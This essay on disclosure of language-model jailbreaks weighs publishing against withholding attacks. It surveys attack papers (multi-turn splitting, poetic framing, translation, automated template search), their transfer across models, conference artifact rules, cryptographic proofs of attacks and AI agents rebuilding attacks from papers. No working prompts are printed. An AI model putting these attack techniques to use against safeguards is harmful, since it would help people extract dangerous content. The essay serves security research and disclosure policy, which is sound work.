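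That broader robustness has been improving faster than "long-term" suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports testing GPT-6 Astra, released in September, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. On a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, OpenAI says, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, refused 59%. The gain came from new training techniques. A developer that relies on a new model for this robustness can't produce it on demand, but may wait months rather than years.

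A developer can also release a fix sooner by accepting a cruder one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because building a precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It could respond to a published jailbreak the same way, by blocking too much at first and narrowing the filter later. Until then, the filter would also block biologists' harmless questions.

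### Attacks that transfer and models nobody can recall

Fixes reach users more easily with a hosted AI model than with most software. The developer changes a filter on its own servers, and the change applies to every user at once. Users don't have to install anything, whereas the Code Red worm spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed an available patch. But the developer can't do this for a competitor's model or for copies of a model that people run themselves.

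Competitors matter because a jailbreak that works on one model sometimes works on others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this is more likely the more strongly the jailbreak works on the first model, and the more similarly the two models represent text internally. They also trained one model to imitate another, using only the second model's answers to harmless questions. Attacks developed on the imitation then transferred better to the original.

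An attacker could use the same trick to practise in private, where no monitoring system counts warnings. That makes account bans less of an obstacle than AISI's experience suggests. It also means authors can't assume a jailbreak is safe to publish just because they tested it only on a small, old model. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems.

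Software has shared weaknesses too, since a flaw in PHP affects everyone who packages it. But the PHP team could at least work out who its packagers were, while no one keeps a list of the models a new jailbreak will work on. Even with such a list, each developer on it would need to make its own fix.

The software analogy is weaker still for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zingg and colleagues note that developers have no established channel for pushing a fix to downloaded copies. Some people run them offline, and others have modified them so much that an update might not work. People also have less reason to install a fix. Someone who patches a web server protects that server, but a criminal who wants to use a jailbroken model to plan an attack on other people won't install the fix, and honest users who install it don't protect anyone from that attack. Prompt injection is closer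 to an ordinary software flaw, because the person running the model is often the victim. Maple and colleagues treat disclosure as riskier when an attack transfers, scales, or affects open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally.

Withholding a jailbreak for an open-weight model may not protect much either. Zingg and colleagues cite several demonstrations that people can cheaply remove a model's safety training by training it a little further. An attacker with the skill and hardware to do that doesn't need a jailbreak. Redaction still stops people who have neither, and it protects any hosted models that the jailbreak would also work on. Authors who redact a jailbreak for an open-weight model should be able to say which of these benefits they expect.

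### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these factors trade off. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a developer fixes a jailbreak *P* days after authors publish it, or *S* days after they report it privately, and that attackers who don't see the details rediscover the jailbreak on day *R*. Exposure means the number of days on which attackers have a working jailbreak:

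- if published: *P*
- if withheld: *S* − *R*, or zero if the fix comes first

Suppose a developer would take 180 days to fix a jailbreak reported privately, but only 30 days if it were published, because of the embarrassment. Publishing gives attackers 30 days to use it. Withholding gives them 90 days if they rediscover it on day 90, but only 10 if they rediscover it on day 170. The two policies give attackers equal time if they rediscover it on day 150, which is the private fix time minus the public fix time.

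So publication reduces exposure only if it speeds up the fix by more days than attackers need to rediscover the flaw. If the developer takes 30 days either way, publishing can't help. Some AI developers may fix flaws almost as quickly without publication. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI had mitigated everything they found by the launch on July 9, though these were invited testers working with a company that wanted to launch. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and attached evidence that it drew out instructions for building a chemical weapon. As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported receiving only an automated reply. With a developer like that, *S* may have no upper limit, and Schneier's argument for publishing applies almost unchanged.

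Nobody knows the rediscovery date in advance, and the uncertainty favours publication more than one might expect. Suppose attackers have the same small chance of rediscovering the jailbreak each day, with an average wait of *m* days. The expected exposure from withholding is then

*S* − *m*(1 − e^(−*S*/*m*)).

With *S* = 180 and *m* = 170, that comes to about 69 days, compared with only 10 when rediscovery was fixed at day 170. The figure is higher because there is a fair chance that someone will rediscover the attack in the first month or two, and an early rediscovery adds many days while a late one saves at most a few. For withholding to match the 30 days from publication, the average wait for rediscovery would have to be about 480 days.

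Counting days also treats all days as equally bad, which unfairly favours publication. Publication gives everyone the jailbreak, while rediscovery may give it to only one group. Suppose a rediscovered jailbreak leads to 5 attacks a day and a published one to 50. With rediscovery on day 90, publishing now means 1,500 attacks over 30 days, and withholding means 450 over 90 days. Withholding leads to fewer attacks whenever the daily rate after publication is more than three times the rate after rediscovery. If attackers had the jailbreak from the first day, the threshold would be six times. Bilge and Dumitraș found that attacks on some software flaws grew by far more than that after disclosure, although one skilled group with a secret method may do more damage per attack than a crowd of imitators.

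The last thing to add is a defender who never receives the details. Suppose the jailbreak also works on a second developer's model, and the authors tell only the first. If they publish, both developers fix it in 30 days. If they withhold it indefinitely, the second developer's model stays open from the day of rediscovery. Over one year, with the exposure of the two developers added together, the results are:

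| Case | Days if published | Days if withheld | Withholding does better if publication multiplies attacks by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, rediscovery on day 90 | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| One developer, rediscovery on day 170 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Second developer never told, day 90 | 60 | 365 | 6.1 |
| Second developer never told, day 170 | 60 | 205 | 3.4 |

With one developer and a late rediscovery, withholding is clearly better. If there is a second developer who hears nothing, publishing is better unless it multiplies attacks by at least 3.4. These figures probably overstate the harm of withholding, because a real company would be likely to notice the attacks during the year. The researchers could also avoid most of the problem by telling both developers on the first day. If each developer then took 180 days to fix the flaw, their combined exposure would be 180 days with rediscovery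 on day 90 and 20 days with rediscovery on day 170.

For an open-weight model already in circulation, *P* and *S* are both effectively infinite, because the old copies never get the fix. Publishing therefore only starts the exposure *R* days earlier. It can make up for that only if the developer trains later models to resist the attack and would not otherwise have known to do so.

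## Which forms of partial disclosure have authors and conferences tried?

Authors can publish only part of an attack or delay releasing some details. Recent attack papers differ in which parts they leave out and who can get the missing material. Some security conferences also require authors to justify what they leave out.

### Publishing everything

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues argued for publishing jailbreak prompts in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of jailbreaks and defences. Its repository holds each attack's prompts, settings and number of queries, along with the model's responses and the judge's verdicts. They noted that jailbreak researchers had hesitated to share this material because others might misuse it, but thought it would be more useful as a starting set of examples for training models to resist jailbreaks.

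Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) were just as open about an attack on much newer models. In *Break Me If You Can*, they printed every prompt word for word and attached the complete source code. The attack spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on an average of 94.7% of the requests in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Its lowest success rate was 61.4%, against Claude Opus 4.5.

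Publishing prompts for a model like GPT-5.1 is riskier than publishing much of what *JailbreakBench* released. That repository includes jailbreaks for Vicuna-13B, a model that Kulshreshtha and colleagues left out of their main results because it lacks safety training.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that publication is essential for understanding the weakness and building stronger defences. They told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek about the attack, but they don't mention any fix or give the date, so readers can't tell how much warning the developers had before publication.

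They also tested a defence that flags a conversation when its content drifts towards known harmful requests. It caught 76% of attacks on GPT-5.1 but also flagged 5% of harmless conversations, which is a lot for a popular service. When they adapted the attack to this defence, the attack's success rate against the monitored model rose from 26% to 43%, but it needed about twice as many queries. Because they published everything, another team can repeat that test or try the same attack on a better monitor.

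### Releasing the code without the prompts it found

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) chose differently what to publish and what to withhold. Their program automatically searches for conversations that get a model to answer harmful requests. They ran it on 50 requests from HarmBench, another public set of requests. It found a working attack for all 50 on three open-weight models and for 45 on a fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then took the 40 most harmful attacks on gpt-oss-120b and tried them unchanged on closed models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7.

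One research team released their search program, judges, settings and the scripts for running everything. They withheld their database of successful attack templates, except for a small set of redacted examples that they hadn't optimised against leading models. They share the full database only with the affected developers, because they say the templates are very good at getting past safety filters and would be dangerous in attackers' hands.

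Because the program is public and gpt-oss-120b is free to download, anyone with enough computing power can build a similar database in private. The transfer results suggest that many of the attacks in it would also work on GPT-5. Withholding the templates still stops people who can't run a research program on rented hardware, probably a large group but not the most worrying one.

The same split prevents anyone outside the affected companies from checking the 70% figure by sending GPT-5 the same 40 attacks, because the search involves chance and a second run will produce different templates. A small developer whose model wasn't in the study would have to run the search itself.

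Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt the general ideas anyway. They add that restricting further release would be right if later evidence showed that releasing the material did more harm than good. By then, however, people would already have copies of the code.

Some papers describe their release as restricted when it leaves out very little. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) calls its release a reproducibility artifact "rather than a turnkey attack tool". But the release contains the source code and scripts needed to reproduce every table, which involves running the attack. It mainly leaves out other companies' model weights and service outputs, which the researchers aren't free to redistribute. The release probably still does little harm, because the attack needs direct access to a model's weights, and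 someone with that access can already strip out the safety training with few resources.

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, released their code, testing tools and a library of reusable attack tactics, and redacted only the harmful outputs in the conversations they published. This does little to hinder attackers, because they can use the code to produce new outputs. It also prevents readers from checking the scoring against the outputs to see which of the judge's decisions were doubtful. The judge agreed with human annotators reasonably well but far from perfectly, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

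Rahman and colleagues are also uncomfortable with this arrangement. They want the field to set up controlled facilities where approved researchers can test leading models, instead of relying on spreading attack tools widely. Most of the models they tried refused to write attacks, and only the Qwen-3 family wrote them consistently. They decided against training the refusals out of another model, partly because they lacked the time and money and partly because they thought such work belonged in a restricted setting.

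### Prompts on request

Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to write attack prompts for *ADVERSA*. Owiredu-Ashley lists the model among the tools released with the paper, but the prompts that worked are available only on request. There were few of these, because the model succeeded in only four of its 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

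Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact wording because it could help attackers without adding much for researchers. The general framings, such as presenting a request as academic work, were already common knowledge, so Owiredu-Ashley had no new technical weakness to report and didn't notify any of the three developers.

The two decisions don't fit together well. If the exact wording would help attackers enough to justify withholding it, it would also help a developer, who could train a filter on it. Sending a few prompts to three companies would have taken little work and revealed nothing to the public.

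Releasing material on request lets the author ask who wants it and why. *ADVERSA* offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers", but doesn't explain how researchers get verified. The arrangement also depends on one person answering email for years, and researchers who need the material later may find that the address no longer works.

### A harmless example in place of the prompts

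Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025) that models often answer harmful requests written as poems. Across the 25 models they tested, poems written by hand worked 62% of the time on average, and ordinary harmful requests that an AI model had turned into verse worked about 43% of the time.

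Researchers who attacked AI models with poems published none of the poems that worked. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, they told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share, and they printed a "sanitized" poem to show the style. They also said they were being cautious because writing a poem that works is "probably easier than one might think".

That reason can also count against withholding the poems. If such a poem is easy to write, withholding the 20 handwritten ones doesn't stop anyone who is willing to try. Someone who rebuilt the conversion step equally well could also expect about the same 43% rate without seeing any of the withheld poems. The 19-point gap doesn't measure how much the handwritten poems would add, though, because the two sets of requests weren't the same.

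Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, called for the data to be released. One argument for releasing it is that 20 poems is a small sample, so a single poem changes any one model's success rate by five percentage points, and readers can't judge whether the poems were typical or unusually good. The secrecy also attracted attention. A month after covering the study, the same outlet covered the hidden prompts in Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, which may have made the technique better known.

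A better argument for withholding the poems is that they worked on many companies' models, so no single developer could have fixed the problem and Bisconti and colleagues would have had to wait for all of them. But this is an argument for a delay. The researchers could have set a date for releasing the poems, after developers had had time to train on them.

### Delay, with and without a court

Some authors publish everything after a delay. In August 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. They waited 90 days, as Project Zero did with software flaws, and then published the attack with working examples. The delay gave OpenAI time to respond before publication, and other researchers could then test the full attack. This approach suited a flaw in one company's product, but when a jailbreak affects 25 models, it is harder to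 say whose fix the authors should wait for.

Companies sometimes want a longer delay than researchers do. Verdult, Garcia and Ege were due to present a paper in August 2013 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security. It described weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. They had notified the chip's manufacturer roughly nine months earlier. Volkswagen, which used the chip in several of its brands, asked them to publish a redacted version, and they declined. In June 2013 the High Court in London temporarily banned publication. The paper appeared in 2015, after negotiations, with one sentence removed.

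The dispute over a small redaction delayed the paper by two years, and the final version differed from the original by a single sentence. The researchers had worked out the cipher from locksmiths' software that had been available online since 2009, so a well-organised gang of car thieves could have done the same. But Volkswagen couldn't patch cars it had already sold. Those cars would have needed new chips and keys, a problem similar to the one Matt Blaze described in buildings with master-key systems. A delay could protect their owners only until thieves worked out the attack themselves, though it also gave manufacturers time to choose a different chip for new models.

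### What conferences require

Conferences can settle some of these disputes before publication because they decide what an accepted paper must include. Security conferences became stricter about ethics after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers. Although that scandal was about the researchers' conduct during a study, the reforms that followed also covered the harm that publishing results might do.

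USENIX Security requires every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts (code, data, prompts and so on) a reader needs to evaluate the work. Authors must make these artifacts available or explain why they can't. For its 2026 conference, USENIX accepted several reasons for withholding artifacts, including preventing people from misusing an attack before defences are in place. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper could be rejected even after provisional acceptance if its authors withheld artifacts without a good reason.

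For 2026 the conference also required an appendix on ethics. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), authors had to identify the people whom the publication of the results might affect, as well as those affected by the research itself. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX relaxed this rule and changed several others:

| | 2026 conference | 2027 conference |
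|---|---|---|
| Ethics appendix | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Security reason given for withholding | To stop misuse before defences are deployed | "Adversarial risk" |
| Withheld artifacts during review | Authors explain why they are missing | Authors submit them to reviewers if at all possible |
| Replication papers | Accepted | No longer accepted |

The 2026 wording implied that the reason for secrecy would end once defences were in place. "Adversarial risk" has no such limit, so an author could cite it for as long as anyone might misuse the attack. Both phrases are only examples in a list, and the organisers may not have intended a change. But authors who withhold prompts under the 2027 rules don't have to say whether or when they will release them.

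The change to what reviewers see is more useful. The academics on the programme committee, who decide which papers to accept, can now expect to see most withheld prompts, under the same confidentiality as the paper itself. They need the prompts because USENIX also requires papers on machine-learning security to explain how general and how practical an attack is, and a reviewer who has seen only a success rate can't check either claim.

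When an attack paper leaves out its prompts, a second team can rebuild the attack and report whether the result holds up. USENIX Security discourages this kind of check by no longer accepting replication papers. The second team would have to add something new or submit elsewhere.

USENIX also offers authors a fairly weak embargo. It normally publishes papers from the first of its two submission rounds after the final versions come in, which is January 14 for the 2027 conference. On request, it will hold a paper until the conference opens on August 11, almost seven months later, whether or not a fix exists by then. Authors may also post a preprint during review, so the embargo delays only the official version.

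### Who checks what authors withhold

Two groups check artifacts at USENIX Security, and one of them, the paper's reviewers, judges the reason for withholding any. If the reviewers rejected the reason at the 2026 conference, the authors had to share the artifacts or lose the paper's place at the conference. USENIX gave exploits for unfixed flaws as an example of what authors might withhold for ethical reasons. Authors with such a reason still had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive. For instance, they couldn't withhold their analysis scripts just because they were withholding the prompts.

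A separate artifact evaluation committee then checks that the public material is online and matches what the authors promised. USENIX doesn't accept hosting on personal websites or GitHub, because authors can delete the files. It recommends archives such as Zenodo, which can also hold sensitive files under restricted access. People can see that the files exist and request them, and the files stay in the archive if the author changes jobs. This would suit the *ADVERSA* prompts much better than an email address, although someone still has to decide who gets access.

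The 2026 committee was also willing to run artifacts that authors couldn't release publicly. Authors could apply for one badge showing that the artifact works and another showing that the committee reproduced the main results. At least two committee members looked at each submission, and they had to keep the material confidential and delete it afterwards. A redacted attack paper with the second badge is much easier to trust than one without it, because people other than the authors have run the attack.

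These badges are optional, however, and the authors who most need an outside check may be the least likely to apply. An attack on a hosted model can also stop working between submission and evaluation if the developer changes a filter. The committee checks whether a result is correct and has no particular reason to ask whether a small AI company could defend itself with what the paper publishes.

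Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues based their ethics analysis on USENIX's 2026 policy, and their paper has an open-science appendix that lists what they released and explains what they withheld. Under the 2026 rules, publishing code while restricting access to a database of templates would be natural, since authors have to publish the parts they can't call sensitive. The rules therefore push authors towards releasing code, even though an attack program can be more useful to a skilled attacker than the prompts it has found.

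ACM CCS, another of the four leading security conferences, has sections for open science and ethics in its 2026 paper template and refers authors to the USENIX Security 2026 policy for detailed guidance. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has had a research ethics committee since 2022. For its 2027 meeting, authors can apply separately for badges for available artifacts, working artifacts and reproduced results. In principle, an author who can't publish the prompts could apply for the reproduced results badge without the available artifacts badge.

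Machine-learning conferences have relied more on self-reporting by authors. As of 2025, NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist asking whether they had released their code and data, and what safeguards they had put on anything with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no about the code and give a reason. ICLR encouraged statements on ethics and reproducibility but didn't require them. ACL, the main conference on language processing, required a checklist covering risks, data and tools. None of the three required a committee to find an ordinary paper's artifacts online before the paper could be accepted.

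### Proving a claim without publishing the attack

Conference reviewers can vouch for an attack whose details are withheld, but readers then have to trust the reviewers. Authors can instead use two cryptographic methods to prove claims about an attack directly to the public.

The simpler one is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly work back to the text or find a second text with the same hash. To commit to an attack, the author takes the full write-up *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and publishes

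*h* = H(*r*, *m*),

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Later the author publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that it matches *h*, which proves that the author had exactly that text when *h* appeared.

The random string matters because attack descriptions can be easy to guess. Suppose the hidden text is a sentence naming one of 10,000 possible software components. Without *r*, an outsider could hash all 10,000 sentences in less than a second and see which one matches. If *r* is 128 random bits, the outsider would have to try up to 2^128 values for each sentence, far more than any computer could try.

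Until the author reveals the text, a commitment proves almost nothing, because the hash of a real attack looks like the hash of any other text. An author could also publish hundreds of hashes, each covering a different guess about where a flaw might be, and later reveal only the correct one. Readers should therefore want to know how many commitments an author has made and how many are still unopened.

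Even after the author reveals the text, the hash proves only that the text is old. The author could have invented any record it contains of a model giving a dangerous answer. Anyone can test a software exploit by installing the old version, but the old version of a hosted AI model may no longer be available. If the attack fails on the current version, nobody can tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the attack never worked.

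Commitments could still solve a few problems in attack papers. If *ADVERSA* had included a hash of its successful prompts, a researcher who received them on request could confirm they were the originals. An evaluator who withholds test prompts from a developer could publish a hash of them before the test. In a dispute over the score, the evaluator could show the prompts to a neutral party and prove that nobody had swapped in harder ones.

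The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a friend who can't tell the colours apart. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

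For a software flaw, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this program leak memory". The prover turns the program into a long series of simple arithmetic steps and proves that some hidden input produces the forbidden result. In 2023 cryptographers did this for Heartbleed, a flaw in old versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Researchers could use such a proof to answer vendors like those Schneier described, who dismissed flaws as "theoretical".

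For a jailbreak, the statement would have to cover both the AI model and the judge: "I know a prompt that makes this model produce an answer that this judge marks as harmful." A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so a 1,000-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 trillion operations. Proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. The prover also needs the model's weights, so an outsider could make such a proof for an open-weight model, but for a closed model such as GPT-5, the developer would have to help, for instance by signing the model's answers.

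The proof would also be only as reliable as the judge. If the judge marked a harmless answer as harmful, the author could still produce a valid proof of that verdict. Proving an attack success rate would be even harder, because the proof would have to cover every test request and every attempt, including failures that an author might prefer to leave out.

The two methods let readers check different things:

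| What a reader can check | Hash before the reveal | Hash after the reveal | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author had the attack by a certain date | No | Yes | Yes, from the date of the proof |
| The attack works on a particular system | No | Only by running it | Yes, if the statement covers that system |
| The result is really harmful | No | Yes, by reading the output | Only as far as the judge is right |
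| How to block the attack | No | Perhaps, from the details | No |

A zero-knowledge proof might persuade a reluctant company to take a report seriously, or help a government decide that a flaw is real. But the company's engineers couldn't use it to train a filter.

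## Can others replicate an attack when the paper leaves details out?

Few authors prove cryptographically that their attacks work, so anyone who wants to check a redacted attack or build a defence against it usually has to rebuild it first, as does an attacker who wants to use it. Redaction doesn't stop attackers if people can easily replicate the attack from the paper, and when it does stop them, it also stops the academics and small developers who didn't get the details privately.

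Reproducing a paper's result without its authors' code used to be slow manual work. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) attempted this for 255 machine-learning papers and called it "independent reproducibility". AI agents can now do it for many jailbreaks in under an hour.

### What AI agents can rebuild

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn jailbreak papers into working programs. Without human help, the agents read each paper, wrote the code and checked it against the paper's description. The researchers then ran each program on the original paper's model and test requests, with the same judge where feasible. The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes to build each of 30 attacks, and the slowest took 96 minutes.

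The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. One attack fell 16 points short of its published rate and another beat its published rate by 20. On average, the rebuilt attacks' rates were only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but this understates the gaps because results above and below the published rates cancel out.

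For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original code, and their versions beat the published success rates by about 2 percentage points on average. The other eight had no usable code, so the agents worked from the papers alone. Their versions of those eight succeeded just under 86% of the time on average, about 4.5 points below the published 90%, and even the weakest worked 75% of the time. A shortfall of that size would hardly matter to an attacker, though it could mislead a researcher who is comparing two defences.

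Some of the shortfall may come from a change in judging rather than the missing code. People judged the original answers for three of the eight attacks, but Fang and colleagues used an AI judge instead. Retries may have reduced the shortfall, because the agents got a second, longer attempt whenever the first fell more than 10 points below the published success rate. This happened for two of the eight attacks. An attacker could also use the published rate to decide whether a rebuilt copy needs more work.

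A rebuilt attack can also match the published rate while working differently from the original. Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand and found only minor differences. All four were attacks with available code, so nobody could make the same comparison for the eight without it.

### How much the authors' code helps

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Having the code raised the success rate by about 5 to 49 percentage points, with the largest gains for complex methods. The attack that gained 49 points had over 2,500 lines of original code. Another attack had a higher success rate than originally reported even when rebuilt from the text alone.

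According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly filled in small details that the text had left open, such as default settings, and added little about how the attacks worked. Complex attacks involve more of these details, which helps explain why they benefited most from the code.

Most attacks would probably benefit by less than 20 points, because Fang and colleagues picked some of the five attacks for having the largest gains in the main experiment. The eight attacks without code lost much less, perhaps because five of those eight build a single prompt and don't search for better ones.

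So withholding the code of a simple attack while publishing everything else gives almost no protection. The protection was real for a complex attack, at least against these agents, which ran on models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Fang and colleagues used a different model to plan the work, the success rate of the most complex attack fell from 100% to 46%, while that of a simple one rebuilt from text alone barely changed. Better models should be able to fill in more of the details that authors leave out.

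Even a faithful copy of an old attack may be of little use against a newer model. Fang and colleagues matched the published results for most of the 30 attacks on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When they tried all 30 on GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, and six never worked. One still succeeded 94% of the time, but a reader of the original papers couldn't have predicted which one.

### When the method itself is missing

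These results measure the effect of missing code and don't test the effect of removing details to prevent misuse. The papers behind the eight attacks without code still described their methods. The agents also had whatever prompts the papers printed, and were instructed to copy them exactly and search the appendices for more. An author worried about misuse would probably remove the prompts first, and perhaps a step of the method as well. Some authors release the code but withhold the prompts.

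In a well-known case from software security, the researcher Dan Kaminsky withheld the method of an attack. In early 2008 he discovered a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant a false address in a DNS server and send people who typed in their bank's name to the attacker's site. Kaminsky told the main software vendors privately, and they released patches together on July 8. He announced which systems the flaw affected and what class of attack it allowed, but asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the method before a conference talk on August 6.

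The vendors had chosen a patch that revealed little about the attack. To plant a false address, an attacker had to forge a reply containing the same 16-bit number as the server's question, which meant guessing one of 65,536 values. The patch made servers also send each question from a randomly chosen port, so the attacker had to guess both the number and the port, out of as many as four billion combinations. Because this made all forgery harder, anyone who studied the patch could see that it protected against forged replies, but not which new trick had made it urgent.

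On July 21, 13 days after the patches, Halvar Flake, a reverse-engineering specialist, published an essentially correct guess about how the attack worked. Matasano, a security firm whose staff already knew the details, then accidentally posted a full explanation. Working exploit code was public within about two days. Withholding the method gave administrators roughly two weeks to install the patches, about half the time Kaminsky had wanted.

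In the earlier exposure calculation, *R* was the day on which attackers rediscover a flaw. In this case *R* was at most 13, because someone else might have worked out the method sooner and kept quiet. People also remember this case partly because the secret came out, so it may make secrets look easier to work out than they usually are.

Anyone guessing at a withheld jailbreak has two advantages over Flake. They can test a guess just by sending it to the model and reading the answer, and if they want to attack the model, any jailbreak that works will do. A researcher who wants to check the paper's result or test a defence against that attack, however, needs the same jailbreak the paper used. Withholding a method can therefore prevent replication without doing much to stop attackers, especially if the paper names a class of attack that has many other working examples.

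### Published success rates that don't hold up

Replication also matters because published success rates are often too high. A 2023 report gave a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and included a shortened answer that appeared to contain instructions for making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried the attack and read the full answers. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

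Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on three models with a new judge, StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Most jailbreaks scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. Many earlier studies had counted any answer as a success unless it contained an obvious refusal. Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at getting a model to answer tended to make its answers worse.

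Other researchers could correct the 43% figure because the attack was public and easy to run. If the original team had withheld the method as too dangerous, developers might have spent time defending against an attack that gave criminals almost nothing. Shortening the harmful answer, a common form of redaction, made the problem harder to see.

More recent work supports them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translation attacks ranked first under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under an AI model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

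Changing the number and arrangement of tries had a similarly large effect. Under the original settings, one attack led another by 32 points. After Nguyen and colleagues changed the settings so that both attacks had at most five tries, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Someone who rebuilt either attack from a paper that didn't state the number of tries could get the method exactly right and still report a failed replication.

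Stricter judges make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people reviewed 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The judge is probably more accurate in ordinary use, because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, giving the judge many chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful. But four other judges did only slightly better than chance on an even mix of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

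Authors who withhold harmful outputs can still help readers with this problem by publishing how often people agreed with the judge on a sample of answers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand to see whether the judge works for their attack.

### Settings that authors could publish safely

Even with an attack's full code, two competent teams can get quite different results. Beyer and colleagues ran a well-known automated attack on one of Meta's Llama models with several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Small tests add uncertainty. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%, and many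 studies use only 50 or 100 requests.

By comparison, the 4.5-point shortfall for the eight attacks without code is small. An average over eight attacks varies less than a single result, but differences in settings and judges could still explain the whole shortfall.

Authors often leave out which version of a model they attacked. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. In 73.6% of them, the description was too vague to identify the exact model, and none of those papers acknowledged the problem. The version can greatly affect how often an attack works. The same set of attacks worked 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the next.

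Authors who withhold prompts for safety could still state the model version, the date of the test, the judge, the number of attempts and the system message, since none of these details helps an attacker much. If they leave these out too, a second team that gets a different result can't tell whether its own settings caused the difference.

### Code that is missing or doesn't run

Even full publication doesn't guarantee replication. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found no code for 60% of them. Of the code that authors had released, 56% didn't run at all, even after the team spent up to an hour per paper trying to fix it. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, report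 that in the same survey only 20% of the code collections tested reproduced the paper's results.

Many of these papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, so their authors would seldom have had a safety reason to withhold code. They more likely lacked the time to tidy it up, or saw little reward in doing so. When nobody can replicate a redacted paper, we therefore shouldn't blame only the redactions, because a similar paper without them might well have come without working code too.

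Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in how often authors released code after conferences introduced artifact evaluation committees, though code that committees had evaluated did work more often. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of security research on AI agents, warns that public artifacts may still be incomplete or impossible to run.

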